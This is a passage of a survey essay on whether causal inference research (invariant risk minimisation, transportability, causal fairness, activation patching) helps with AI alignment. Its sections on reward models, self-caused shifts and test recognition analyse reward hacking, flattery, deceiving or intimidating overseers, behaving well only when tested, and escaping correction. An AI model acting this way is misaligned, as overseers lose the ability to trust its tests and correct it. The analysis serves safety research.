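|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training without colour | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The method performed nearly as well as a network given images without colour, although nobody had specified that colour was the problem. The small difference between the two training environments was enough to show that colour was unreliable.

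However, the result depended on careful tuning. *Fishr* (2021) lists the settings, which the original researchers chose by random search over 50 trials. These settings include a penalty weight of about 91,257 and a warm-up of 190 training steps. A developer facing an unfamiliar shift would need a way to choose such settings without seeing the new data.

### Transportability

Sometimes researchers already know a good deal about how two settings differ. Transportability theory shows when that knowledge is enough to move a causal finding from one setting to the other. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, imagine a trial in Los Angeles whose results a health authority wants to use in New York, where people are older. Invented numbers make the calculation concrete. The treatment cures 60% of younger patients and 30% of older ones, and younger people make up 70% of patients in Los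 Angeles and 40% in New York. If age is the only relevant difference, then:

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z)$$

The asterisk marks New York, z is the age group, x is the treatment and y is a cure. The cure rate is 51% in Los Angeles and should be 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 42% in New York.

Suppose the trial recorded language skill instead of age, and average scores differed between the cities. The Los Angeles result applies unchanged if the ages are the same and New Yorkers acquire language skills earlier, but it needs correcting if the scores differ because the ages do. Since nobody recorded age, researchers can't tell from the data which explanation is true.

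Pearl and Bareinboim represent such knowledge in a selection diagram, a causal graph with an extra node pointing to each variable whose mechanism may differ between the two settings. If a variable has no extra node, its mechanism is assumed to be the same in both. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives a graphical test for whether the finding can be carried over to the new setting, given any such diagram. If every variable has an extra node, the old trial is useless and researchers have to start again.

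The theory builds on Pearl's do-calculus, a set of rules for converting statements about interventions into statements about data. Ilya Shpitser, who apparently wrote the forum comment dismissing causal work in AI safety, helped develop this tool, which defenders of that work use. He was among those who proved in 2006 that the rules can identify every causal effect that the data and the graph determine.

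Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that a selection diagram requires more knowledge than an ordinary causal graph. Its users have to know which mechanisms differ between settings, and that is often what a developer most wants to find out.

### How causal methods compare with ordinary training

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four inventors of invariant risk minimisation, soon produced some of the strongest evidence against it. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) compared nine training methods on seven collections of images, each with several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. They hid each domain in turn, trained on the rest and tested on the hidden one. For each method and hidden domain, they tried 20 random combinations of settings, and they repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

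They also varied how they chose the settings. One method used spare data from the training domains, and another used data from the hidden domain, which a real developer wouldn't have.

| | Coloured digits | All seven collections |
|---|---|---|
| *Settings chosen on training domains* | | |
| Ordinary training | 52.0% | 67.0% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 51.8% | 66.0% |
| *Settings chosen on the hidden domain* | | |
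| Ordinary training | 58.5% | 68.9% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.2% | 69.2% |

Each figure for the coloured digits is an average over the three environments, each hidden in turn. This problem was designed for invariant risk minimisation, but the method beat ordinary training by a wide margin only when the experimenters chose the settings using data from the hidden environment. When they chose the settings by holding out each training domain in turn, it led by only 36.3% to 34.2%, and both methods did worse than random guessing. No other method improved on ordinary training by more than one point on average. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) later found the same pattern on five of the collections, with 63.3% for ordinary training and 61.6% for invariant risk minimisation.

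*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) gives one theoretical reason for these results. It shows that, even in simple linear problems, the method can fail unless there are more training environments than unstable features. A predictor can then satisfy the method's constraint while using unstable features, and have lower training error than the truly stable predictor. For more flexible models, the paper constructs predictors that look almost stable in training but behave like ordinary ones when the new data differ enough, which is when the method was meant to help.

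For linear problems, the original theorem already required more than d − r + d/r training environments, where d is the number of input dimensions and r is the number the representation keeps. With d = 100 and r = 50, that means more than 52. Arjovsky and colleagues considered this requirement pessimistic because two environments had often been enough in their experiments.

The practical penalty causes further failures. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) swapped the roles of the two features, so that colour was reliable and shape wasn't. The abstract problem is the same, but the penalised version failed most clearly in the swapped case. This suggests that its success with the original digits depended partly on how networks process shapes and colours.

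Perhaps these algorithms do poorly only because they fail to find the causal features. Nastl and Hardt tested this in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* (2024). For 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education, they used background knowledge to select the features that plausibly cause each outcome, then trained models in one domain and tested them in another. In every task, models that used all the features were more accurate than models limited to causal ones, both in the original domain and in the new one. Models limited to causal features also didn't lose less accuracy in the new domain.

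The river calculation shows how this can happen. Effects of the outcome, and variables that share a cause with it, can predict it so well that they remain useful after becoming several times noisier. The shifts between, say, American states or hospital departments may rarely be large enough to make discarding these variables worthwhile. Nastl and Hardt's results are therefore strong evidence against restricting ordinary models to causal features as a routine precaution, though they are less informative about a gauge that somebody jams on purpose.

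### Are the tests fair?

Defenders of causal methods make two main replies. The first is that the benchmarks mostly lack the kind of shift these methods were designed for. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves note that, except for the coloured digits, a new domain changes how the images look but probably not their correct labels. Arjovsky and colleagues had predicted that ordinary training would do well in such cases. When people label a picture by looking at it, the picture causes the label, so the relation the network learns is already the stable one. A causal method should help more when the input is an effect of what is being predicted, as when a doctor infers a tumour from an X-ray.

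The other reply is that the benchmarks contain too few training domains. Most have four or six, and *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* argues that this is too few to compare methods' worst-case performance meaningfully. Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, argue that the usual guarantees for invariant prediction hold only if the training domains together cover every combination of stable and unstable features. A network that recognises cows, for example, would need to be trained on cows of every kind against every background. With few domains, nobody can check whether this condition holds, and trying to enforce stability anyway may lead a network to discard information it needs.

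These replies explain the results, but they also weaken the case for causal methods. If a method works only when developers have many well-chosen environments, most developers can't rely on it. Vuong and colleagues also report that ensembles, which combine several networks or average their weights, beat ordinary training by a wide margin. Ensembles don't require anyone to identify a cause. Vuong and colleagues use a causal model to explain why ensembles work, which is a smaller role than causal methods were supposed to have.

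*Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) reports improvements from a new variant, but its tests still include coloured digits. None of this work has shown a dependable advantage over ordinary training across realistic shifts. The *ACED* tests of 2026, described in the previous section, pose a different problem, because the model can run experiments to test what is stable instead of having to infer it from data that somebody else collected.

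### Judges that reward length

Reward modelling is the best candidate for carrying this research over to alignment. Developers often ask people which of two answers to a question they prefer, and train a reward model to predict these choices. They then train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to prefer longer answers because they contain more information, the reward model may learn to reward length itself. It may learn to reward flattery in the same way.

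This resembles the coloured digits example, with length in place of colour. But here the reward model's mistakes shape what the language model learns to pursue, so they can cause goal misgeneralisation, which greater intelligence doesn't correct.

Earlier work on text showed that people can break such correlations by editing examples. Models trained on film reviews learned to treat "horror" as a negative word. Editors then reversed each review's verdict, changing only what was necessary, so that "horror" appeared equally often in good and bad reviews. In *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) tested whether people can also pick out the words that matter. A simple classifier trained on about 1,700 film reviews was 79.9% accurate on restaurant and business reviews from Yelp. When they replaced the words people had marked as decisive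 with random ones and retrained the classifier, its accuracy on Yelp fell by about 29 points. When they replaced all the other words instead, its accuracy rose by 1.5 points on Yelp but fell by about 10 on film reviews.

In 2024, Liu, Xiong and colleagues applied a related idea to reward models in *RRM: Robust Reward Model Training Mitigates Reward Hacking*. Their causal graph separates the qualities that make an answer suit a particular question from features unrelated to the question, such as length and format. They add training comparisons with answers borrowed from other questions, labelling an answer written for the question as better than a borrowed one and two borrowed answers as tied.

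Suppose the longer answer wins 70 of 100 original comparisons. We add 200 comparisons in which each original answer, whether or not people preferred it, beats a borrowed one. Borrowed answers are about as long as the originals on average, so the longer answer should win about half of these. It then wins about 170 of all 300 comparisons, or 57%. Length now predicts the winner much less reliably, and the ties directly train the reward model not to reward length alone.

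Liu and colleagues trained a reward model from Gemma-2-9b-it, a small language model. Their method raised its accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 80.6% to 84.2%. They also trained language models with the old and new reward models. After correcting for length, 33.5% of answers were judged better than a reference model's with the old reward model, and 52.5% with the new one.

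That is a useful gain on a problem that matters for alignment, and the causal graph shows both which comparisons to add and what the method will miss. The extra comparisons discourage praise that would fit any question, because it doesn't depend on what was asked. Agreeing with an opinion that the user has just expressed does depend on the question, so this kind of flattery can still score as a good answer. A reward model that is right 84% of the time on a benchmark also still makes mistakes that a language model can learn to exploit.

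### Every guarantee needs an assumption

A more general lesson also carries over. Results from a training environment guarantee nothing about a new one unless some assumption connects the two. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches*, state one set of sufficient conditions. They divide whatever produces an image into core factors, which determine its label, and everything else. A model makes the best possible predictions in a new domain if:

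- the core factors determine the label and combine with the other factors to produce the image in the same way everywhere;
- the model's predictions depend only on the core factors;
- the model is as accurate as possible on the training data;
- every value of the core factors that occurs in the new domain also occurred in training.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call such assumptions untestable and compare them to a scientific theory that has survived so far. Ordinary training also makes an untestable assumption, that new data will resemble the old. Causal methods still rely on assumptions, but they require people to say which mechanisms they expect to stay the same.

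When someone claims that an AI system is safe because it passed its tests, a reviewer can ask for the selection diagram, which would show the mechanisms that the developers assume won't change between testing and use. The request matters because Bellot and colleagues show that past behaviour may not rule out any future behaviour when observers don't know how the environment has changed. But the diagram doesn't show that the assumptions are true, and advanced agents could break them in ways that a change of hospital or camera doesn't.

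### When the system causes the shift

Most robustness research assumes that the model doesn't cause the shift in data. For example, New York's population is older than the trial's, regardless of what the statisticians predict. An agent, however, can change its own environment. A gauge jammed at a million would normally be an unlikely accident, but if the agent is rewarded for high readings, jamming the gauge becomes its best policy.

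The formal aim of invariant risk minimisation partly allows for this. Arjovsky and colleagues want to minimise the error in the worst environment:

$$R^{\text{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R^e(f)$$

The set of environments includes one where somebody fixes the gauge at a million. If the guarantee covers the worst shift, it matters less who caused the shift. But the set excludes environments that change the average outcome for given values of its direct causes. Peters and colleagues likewise assume that nobody interferes with the outcome itself.

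An agent has reason to interfere with that mechanism when the outcome is its overseer's approval. In training, approval might depend on the quality of the agent's work. An agent that learns to deceive or intimidate the overseer changes how approval depends on quality. We could add deception to the graph as another cause of approval, but we would have to think of it beforehand and collect data in which it varies.

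Training a language model against a reward model already produces a mild version of this problem. As the language model's scores improve, its answers become less like those in the human comparisons used to train the reward model, and it moves especially towards answers that the reward model overrates. The reward model can therefore be less accurate during this training than on a fixed benchmark. Developers can collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model, as long as people can still recognise the bad answers.

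### When the system recognises the test

A photograph gives a network no sign of whether it is being tested, but a capable agent may notice such signs, such as artificial files or a simulated company, and behave differently because of them.

In causal terms, whether the agent is in a test becomes an input to its decision. Let T be 1 in a test and 0 in real use. One agent always follows instructions, and another follows them only when T = 1. Every test environment has T = 1, so the two agents behave identically in all of them. Adding more test environments won't distinguish them if the second agent can tell that each one is a test. Zhang and colleagues' last condition fails here because T = 0, which matters in real use, never occurred in training.

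So the usual advice to collect more diverse environments is incomplete. Evaluators also have to vary whether the agent believes it is being tested, perhaps by making tests indistinguishable from real work or by using records of real work. Causal reasoning makes this requirement clear, because meeting it means intervening on T while holding everything else fixed. But evaluators can't safely set T to 0 for a dangerous task, and a very capable agent may be better at recognizing a test than evaluators are at disguising it.

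### When one failure is too many

Benchmarks usually report average accuracy, or sometimes accuracy in the worst group. Using either measure means treating failures as losses that people can add up and learn from. For long-term risk, what matters is whether a catastrophic failure ever happens.

Consider a system that makes a disastrous choice once in every 10,000 important decisions, with each decision independent of the others. A test with 1,000 decisions would find no failures about 90% of the time. Over 10,000 real decisions, the probability of at least one disaster is:

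$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{10{,}000} \approx 63\%$$

A one-point difference in average accuracy, roughly the size that decides the benchmark comparisons, is almost no evidence about failures this rare. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz write that only time can tell whether an assumption about new domains was a good one, and they see promise in systems that adapt after deployment. People can accept waiting to find out with a network that sorts photographs, because they can correct it after it makes mistakes.

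Invariant causal prediction suits these higher stakes better in one respect, because it returns no answer when the environments don't reveal a cause. A monitor that worked this way could pass uncertain cases to a person instead of guessing. However, its error guarantee would still assume that nothing had changed the mechanism behind the outcome, and a system trying to escape correction might change that mechanism.

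## Does causal research on fairness carry over to long-term risk?

Researchers had begun to define fairness in causal terms by 2017, several years before the causal definitions of harm and deception described earlier. Others have since tested those definitions of fairness, proved theorems about them and disputed their foundations. Fairness is therefore a useful precedent for anyone who wants to define safe behaviour in the same way.

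The earliest formal definitions compared statistics. Demographic parity, for example, requires a company to hire men and women at the same rate. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, instead ask whether a person would have received the same prediction had she belonged to a different group. Let A be the protected attribute, such as sex or race, X everything else we observe about the person, and Ŷ the prediction. The prediction is counterfactually fair if, for every possible value y and every alternative a′:

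$$P(\hat Y_{A \leftarrow a'} = y \mid X = x, A = a) = P(\hat Y_{A \leftarrow a} = y \mid X = x, A = a)$$

We calculate each side with the usual three steps for a counterfactual. A model that uses only information unaffected by the attribute always passes.

Researchers disagree about how much this adds. One paper claims that counterfactual fairness is basically demographic parity, but *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects this. For example, a company that hired the best tenth of its male applicants and a random tenth of its female applicants would satisfy demographic parity but not counterfactual fairness, because a highly qualified woman would have had a better chance of being hired if she had been a man.

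A model can be unfair even if it never sees a protected attribute such as race. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to buy red cars. People of one race like red cars more than other people do, but drive no more aggressively. An insurer that sets prices by car colour alone will overcharge people of that race. Suppose a driver's liking for red (X) equals her aggression (U) plus 1 if she belongs to that race (A = 1). Then U = X − A, so an insurer that knows her race can subtract its influence and charge for aggression alone.

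### Choosing which paths are fair

Counterfactual fairness rules out every influence of the attribute, however indirect. Consider a company that hires for two departments:

| | Apply to engineering | Hired there | Apply to sales | Hired there | Hired overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 80% | 50% | 20% | 20% | 44% |
| Women | 20% | 40% | 80% | 10% | 16% |

Sex affects the decision directly, because each department hires women at a rate ten points lower than it hires men, and indirectly, through the choice of department. To separate the two effects, suppose that women kept applying to the same departments but the company treated them as it treats men. It would then hire 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 20% = 26% of them. So the direct effect accounts for 10 points of the 28-point gap, and the choice of department accounts for the other 18.

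Path-specific fairness lets people decide which of these paths are unfair. Let D be the decision, Π the set of unfair paths, and W some facts about the applicant. The rule is:

$$E[D_{\Pi, A, a'} \mid W] = E[D \mid W]$$

The left-hand side is the applicant's chance of being hired if we changed her sex to a′ along the unfair paths only. If only the direct path is unfair, the company can satisfy the rule by hiring 26% of women and 44% of men. If both paths are unfair, it has to hire women and men at the same rate.

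Berkeley's graduate admissions in the 1970s are a well-known case with a similar structure. The university accepted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. The gap arose because women applied more often to the competitive departments, and it vanished when each department was considered separately. Judea Pearl counts the direct effect of sex on admission as discrimination, but not the effect through choice of department. But a university could pass that test while giving few places to the subjects that women prefer, and we can't tell from the admissions figures whether that would be fair.

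This mathematics has already carried over to AI safety. Our calculation combined how the company treats men with which departments women choose. Path-specific training uses the same kind of calculation, combining the clicks on an angry feed with the opinions a calm feed would have produced.

### Unfairness that training introduces

A system can also be less fair than the data it learned from. Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, call this introduced unfairness and study it with the same graphs that Carey and Everitt used for incentives. They compare the gap between groups in a model's predictions (Ŷ) with the gap in the real outcomes (Y):

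$$\text{introduced gap} = \big|E[\hat Y \mid \text{women}] - E[\hat Y \mid \text{men}]\big| - \big|E[Y \mid \text{women}] - E[Y \mid \text{men}]\big|$$

In one example, job applicants have degrees in either maths or statistics, and 80% of the men but 20% of the women studied maths. Mathematicians pass a hiring test 51% of the time and statisticians 49%, so men pass 1.2 points more often than women. A model that must predict "pass" or "fail" does best by predicting that every mathematician will pass and every statistician will fail. It then predicts a pass for 80% of men and 20% of women, and the gap grows to 60 points. If the model could report probabilities of 51% and 49% instead, the average gap between men and women would stay at 1.2 points.

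Reporting probabilities doesn't always help. Suppose men and women have equal musical aptitude and do equally well in a final exam. A model predicts the exam result from an earlier test, which 10% of women with high aptitude fail by mistake, although men with high aptitude never do. If M is aptitude, T the earlier test, Y the exam result and A sex, the graph is:

$$A \to T \leftarrow M \to Y$$

The most accurate model gives women a lower average prediction by four points, even though the exam results it learned from contain no gap.

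The explanation uses d-separation, the rule for deciding when one variable can be informative about another. The test result is a common effect of sex and aptitude, so once the model has the result, sex becomes informative about aptitude. A woman who failed is more likely to be talented than a man who failed. In incentive analysis, this means sex has value of information. Ashurst and colleagues prove that when training rewards a model for predicting the average outcome, the best models can all introduce a gap only if the protected attribute has value of information that the model lacks. An engineer can therefore check for this problem with one of the graphical tests described earlier.

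The remedy is to tell the model each applicant's sex, much as the insurer needed to know each driver's race. In the music example, this removes the average gap. Women who failed the first test rise from 10% to 14%, but women who passed fall from 90.5% to 90.3%. A woman who passed could reasonably complain that the model marked her down for being a woman.

As with other incentives, the graph can rule out introduced unfairness but can't confirm it. Ashurst and colleagues generated random six-variable models that met their graphical conditions for introduced unfairness. The best predictor introduced a gap of more than one point in 20% of the models with yes-or-no predictions and in 16% with probabilities. So most of the graph's warnings were false alarms or concerned very small gaps, though random models may not resemble real ones.

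Another of their examples has a more worrying implication for safety. Human reviewers score maths and statistics degrees equally, at 5, but unfairly add 1 for men and subtract 1 for women. A model that sees only the degree learns to imitate these scores. Since 80% of the mathematicians are men and 80% of the statisticians are women, it gives maths 5.6 and statistics 4.4. The total gap between men and women falls from 2 points to 0.72, so by that measure the model is fairer than the reviewers. But it penalises statistics, which the reviewers valued as highly as maths. An auditor who had labelled the path through the degree as fair would miss this.

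Removing an influence along one path can shift it to another. Something similar happened in the MONA loan experiment, where a penalty for mentioning nationality led the ordinarily trained model to convey it through tone. This is the clearest example of a lesson from fairness research that also applies to reward hacking.

### A theorem against causal fairness

A fair decision rule can still leave everybody worse off. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, study a college with a limited number of places. Every stakeholder wants more graduates, and each may also want more students from an under-represented group. The value of admitting an applicant with characteristics x is:

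$$u(x) = P(\text{graduates if admitted} \mid x) + \lambda \cdot [\,x \text{ is in the under-represented group}\,]$$

The square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside them is true and 0 otherwise. Stakeholders differ only in λ ≥ 0, the weight they give to diversity. A policy is "strongly Pareto dominated" if every stakeholder prefers another policy that the college could follow without extra places.

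The theorem covers any set of stakeholders and applicants that meets some fairly mild conditions, mainly these:

- Stakeholders agree about which applicants are worth admitting at all, and about how to rank applicants within each group. They may disagree about how to weigh one group against another.
- The value of admitting an applicant varies continuously, so no large block of applicants is exactly tied.
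- Every group can contain applicants worth admitting.

For almost every population of applicants, any policy that satisfies counterfactual or path-specific fairness is then strongly Pareto dominated. "Almost every" means the exceptions are as unlikely as a coin landing on an exact point chosen in advance.

The theorem also covers two definitions that compare groups by what would happen to their members under each decision. The proof is easiest to explain with one of them, counterfactual equalised odds. It requires the college to admit the same share of each group's applicants who would graduate, and the same share of each group's applicants who would not. An efficient college sets a minimum standard for each group and takes everyone above it. With two groups, the number of places and the rule for applicants who would graduate are usually enough to fix both standards. The rule for applicants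 who would not graduate then holds only by coincidence, and a slight change in the population would break it.

A second theorem implies that counterfactual fairness forces the college in the admissions example to hold a lottery. The college sees only race and a test score, and race affects the score through educational opportunities. Suppose the applicant with the best chance of admission has a 90% chance. Had her race been different, she might have had any of the possible scores, so counterfactual fairness requires her chance to equal the average chance across applicants of the other race with those scores. None of them has a chance above 90%, so they must all have exactly 90%. The same argument, starting from one of them, shows that everyone of her own race has a 90% chance too. Everyone must therefore have the same chance, which is 50% if the college has places for only half of its applicants.

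Some invented numbers show who loses. Two groups each have 500 applicants, and the college has 500 places. Strong applicants graduate 90% of the time and weak ones 40%. The first group has 300 strong applicants, and the second, which is under-represented, has 200. The table compares the lottery's average result with a policy that takes 240 strong applicants from the first group, and all 200 strong applicants and 60 weak ones from the second:

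| | Lottery | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Students from the under-represented group | 250 | 260 |
| Graduates | 325 | 420 |

The alternative is better whether a stakeholder cares about graduates, diversity or both. In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, Nilforoshan and colleagues likewise found that each causal definition of fairness they tested led to fewer graduates and less diversity than the college could have achieved.

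The lottery result depends on how race affects scores. If race lowered every score in a group by the same amount, the college could set a lower standard for that group and remain fair. That is why the insurer could solve the red car problem by subtraction. But if the effect varies between applicants, the college can't tell how much to add back to each score. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and race didn't affect age, it could treat people of different ages differently, but it would still have to ignore their scores.

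Both theorems assume that the college can use only the facts it observes. The first also judges policies entirely by whom the college admits and how those students do. Someone who thinks applicants have a right to a decision free of racial influence, whatever the consequences, could accept the first theorem and still keep the definition, though few people who hold that view would want a lottery.

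Nilforoshan and colleagues criticize using causal definitions of fairness as constraints, but their criticism doesn't apply to using causal models for prediction. They suggest that designers should choose the policy with the best expected consequences, and estimating the consequences of a decision is a causal problem.

### Can we switch someone's sex in a model?

So far we have treated sex and race as variables that we can set while leaving other things alone. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that this misunderstands what these categories are. Structural causal models assume modularity, meaning that we can change one mechanism in a graph without disturbing the others. To isolate the direct effect of sex on hiring, for example, we have to change an applicant's sex while holding her choice of department fixed.

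Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many of the supposed effects of sex are part of what it is to belong to a sex in our society. People expect women to prefer some subjects, earn less or look after children, and these expectations help give the category its social meaning. If we hold all these social features fixed and change only the physical ones, we remove what makes sex discrimination a distinctive wrong. Discrimination based on the physical features alone would be more like rejecting people for having attached earlobes. They suggest drawing diagrams of what makes up a social category, so that people can debate which ways of treating its members are wrong.

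A common reply is to change what the decision-maker perceives. Researchers have sent employers applications that differ only in the name at the top, which avoids having to define what it would mean to change the applicant's sex itself. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think most interpretations of such experiments repeat the same mistake. The experiments still show whether the name changed the decision, though not what the applicant's life would have been like as a man.

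An analyst who accepts sex as a variable still needs the right graph. Suppose half of all men and half of all women are well qualified for a job. Every man applies, and so does every well-qualified woman, but only half of the other women do. Two thirds of the female applicants are then well qualified, compared with half of the male ones. Sex affected only who applied, but an analyst who has only the applications might draw an arrow from sex to qualifications and conclude that some of the men who were not well qualified would have been if they were women. Everybody in a company's records has gone through some selection of this kind, and an analyst can't detect it from the records alone.

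A coarser graph can reduce the burden. In *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022), Plečko and Bareinboim propose a "standard fairness model" that groups variables into the protected attribute, the outcome, confounders, and mediators such as department, through which the attribute affects the outcome. They work out which measures of fairness researchers can compute from data under these assumptions. A later extension separates the variables within each group, so that an analyst can treat some of them as business necessities. With this model, an analyst needn't draw every arrow, but she still has to decide whether a variable such as neighbourhood is a confounder or a mediator. *Fair Enough?* (2023), a review of these methods, finds that closer analysis often reveals a more complicated structure, and advises people to discuss each variable's role before choosing a measure.

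Defenders also argue that rejecting causal graphs doesn't remove such assumptions. According to *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018), causal models make the assumptions behind intuitive ideas of fairness explicit, and ideas that don't match the real causal relationships can lead to bad results. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) offers principles for explicitly stating the choices made in a counterfactual. This is a good defence against critics who prefer simple statistics, but it doesn't answer Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, because an explicit assumption can still be wrong.

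This objection applies to only some of the variables that matter for alignment. Pressing a shutdown button is a physical event, so we can change whether it happens while holding other things fixed. A person's autonomy is more like a social category. It consists partly of having accurate information, real alternatives and time to think, so it may make no sense to ask what would happen if we reduced her autonomy but left those unchanged. Engineers who want to protect autonomy would do better to list what it consists of than to represent it as a single node in a causal model.

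### Who thinks fairness research helps?

In 2020, Andrew Critch scored ten areas of AI research by how much they would help prevent AI from posing risks comparable to human extinction. He gave fairness 6 out of 10 and robustness to changed data 1 out of 10. He called the scores entirely subjective.

Critch gave robustness a low score for two reasons. He expected companies to use progress in the field mostly to release more AI systems sooner, and he thought that researchers in the area rarely reflect on the structure of society and so don't see the consequences of the technology they help build. One reader objected that developers consider other qualities besides reliability. If they release a system when its combined reliability and speed are good enough, then better methods for reliability should make the released system more reliable and somewhat slower. Critch replied that reliability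 matters so much in practice that he treats it as roughly the only factor. On that view, if a company releases a system once it works 99% of the time, better methods lead to an earlier release but not a more reliable system at release.

Critch's case for fairness is mainly political. He expects society to demand things of AI companies, such as fair decisions now and protection against extinction later. Legislators are reluctant to require what looks impossible, and companies can more easily refuse it. Researchers who show that a demand is feasible therefore make it easier to enforce, and success with fairness helps to legitimise the governance of AI in general. He also thinks that people fight less when things are fairer. He valued that technical researchers were thinking about fairness at all, even though they hadn't found the best definition, and he acknowledged that most of them weren't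 working with extinction in mind.

Another reader worried that many public demands on companies are unjust or ineffective, for example, when established firms shape regulations to keep out competitors. Critch agreed that researchers should support only legitimate demands.

None of these reasons depends on causal graphs. Fairness research could help governance in the way Critch describes even if every causal definition failed, and a perfect definition wouldn't help much if nobody required companies to use it. But the theorem of Nilforoshan and colleagues does matter to Critch's argument, because he insists that researchers shouldn't exaggerate their solutions. If a college adopted counterfactual fairness and ended up admitting students by lottery, opponents of regulation could cite the result as proof that the demand for fairness was unreasonable.

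Critch's scores also don't measure whether technical results carry over. The mathematics of robustness is closer than the mathematics of fairness to the problem of a system that behaves well in tests and badly afterwards, but he rated robustness research low because of what companies would do with it. He gave alignment research low scores for similar reasons, so his argument for fairness research isn't an argument that it helps with alignment.

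Others see more continuity between ordinary machine learning and long-term risk. In a later online post, Dan Hendrycks and a co-author presented work on well-known research problems, including robustness to deliberate attacks, as a way to reduce existential risk. Carey notes that some experts, by contrast, regard the loss of control over AI as unrealistic, or as a distraction from making systems fair and interpretable. He proposes writing specifications for controllable systems, as others have for fair ones, and comparing the two to look for general principles of safe design.

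### From job applicants to agents

The college lottery is the most useful precedent for Carey's project. It shows that a reasonable-sounding definition can permit only useless policies, and that people can discover this by working out the best policy it allows. Definitions of safety have the same weakness. A system that its overseer always switches off can satisfy Carey and Everitt's definition of safe shutdown, and in Sahbane and colleagues' second game, path-specific training against deception also prevented honest signalling.

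The proof itself doesn't carry over. It concerns a decision-maker that sorts people into groups and accepts a limited number of them, whereas an agent chooses a long series of actions that affect one another. An alignment researcher would need a new proof for each definition.

Fairness research also shows that definitions of a value can conflict. Suppose a lender wants every group to have the same approval rate for reliable borrowers, the same repayment rate among approved applicants, and the same share of reliable borrowers among refused applicants. It generally can't meet all three aims if overall repayment rates differ between groups and it refuses some reliable borrowers. Kusner and colleagues respond that if the differences result from unjust treatment, the lender shouldn't base its decisions on repayment. Safety goals conflict as well. A system can't both obey its user and prevent harm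 when the user asks for something harmful. But this conflict is obvious without a causal graph, so the lesson from fairness research adds little unless someone can prove that an apparently consistent set of safety requirements is impossible to meet.

Disagreements about paths are more instructive. Two people could accept every number in the hiring table and still disagree about whether the path through department is fair. A similar disagreement can arise over a recommender system that changes its users' opinions. A careful article and a frightening rumour both act through the arrow from posts to opinions. To allow one and forbid the other, engineers have to divide that arrow, which requires a view about which kinds of persuasion are acceptable. A seemingly technical dispute about the graph may therefore be about values.

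The two fields differ most in what the system can do. Most fairness research concerns a narrow system that makes a single decision about each person. The system can't change an applicant's sex, and an auditor can submit two applications that differ only in the name. An agent acts over time, may affect the people who check it, and could recognise an audit. Even a hiring system resembles an agent in one respect when its past decisions influence who applies. If women stop applying to a department that rejects them, a causal graph of a single decision leaves out the arrow from this year's decisions to next year's applicants.

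Carey's concept of a response incentive, where every optimal policy responds to some variable, applies to both fields, though designers don't want a hiring system to respond to sex and do want an agent to respond to an instruction to stop. Causal graphs are better at showing that a system doesn't respond to a variable than that it does. If no path runs from sex to the decision, sex can't affect the decision, whatever functions relate the variables. But a path from the instruction to the agent's action shows only that the instruction could affect the action. Engineers can therefore use graphs to help prove that an agent has no incentive to influence the instruction, but they need to know the functions, or test the agent, to find out whether it will obey.

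## What do causal experiments on neural networks contribute?

Experiments on a neural network can show both what happens after an intervention and what would have happened without it, which is impossible when giving a drug to a single patient. A network turns its input into an output through layers of numbers called activations. An experimenter can record any activation, change it and run the same input again. If the network's weights and any random choices stay fixed, any difference between the two runs is due to that change. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, point out that only computing power limits such experiments, whereas neuroscientists have nowhere near this much access to brains.

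We can observe what a network does both with a change and without it, so questions about its own workings avoid the cross-world problem that affects definitions of harm and fairness. But these experiments don't show what would have happened to the people the network's output affects.

### Patching one activation

Activation patching means copying activations from one run of a network into another. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, study a task in which a language model completes sentences like "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to". The right answer is "Juana". Perhaps the model first works out whether the giver was named first or second, and then picks the other person. We can test whether a particular group of activations records the giver's position:

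1. Run the model on this sentence, called the base, and check that it answers "Juana". The giver was named second.
2. Run it on a source sentence, "Ana and Ben found a coin. Ana gave it to", and save the activations. The giver was named first, and the answer is "Ben".
3. Run the base sentence again, replace the chosen activations with the saved ones, and let the rest of the network continue as usual.
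4. Compare the new answer with the old one.

If the chosen activations record only the giver's position, the model should now answer "Kristi". If it answers "Ben", the activations probably carry the answer itself. If it still answers "Juana", the activations may not affect its choice. The source sentence needs different names because, if Juana and Kristi appeared in both sentences, the model would answer "Kristi" under either of the first two explanations.

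The calculation has the same form as the one in the hiring example, which combined women's choice of department with the company's treatment of men. We had to assume in that example that the two could be combined, but with a neural network we can run the combination and look at the result.

### When does a simple model explain a network?

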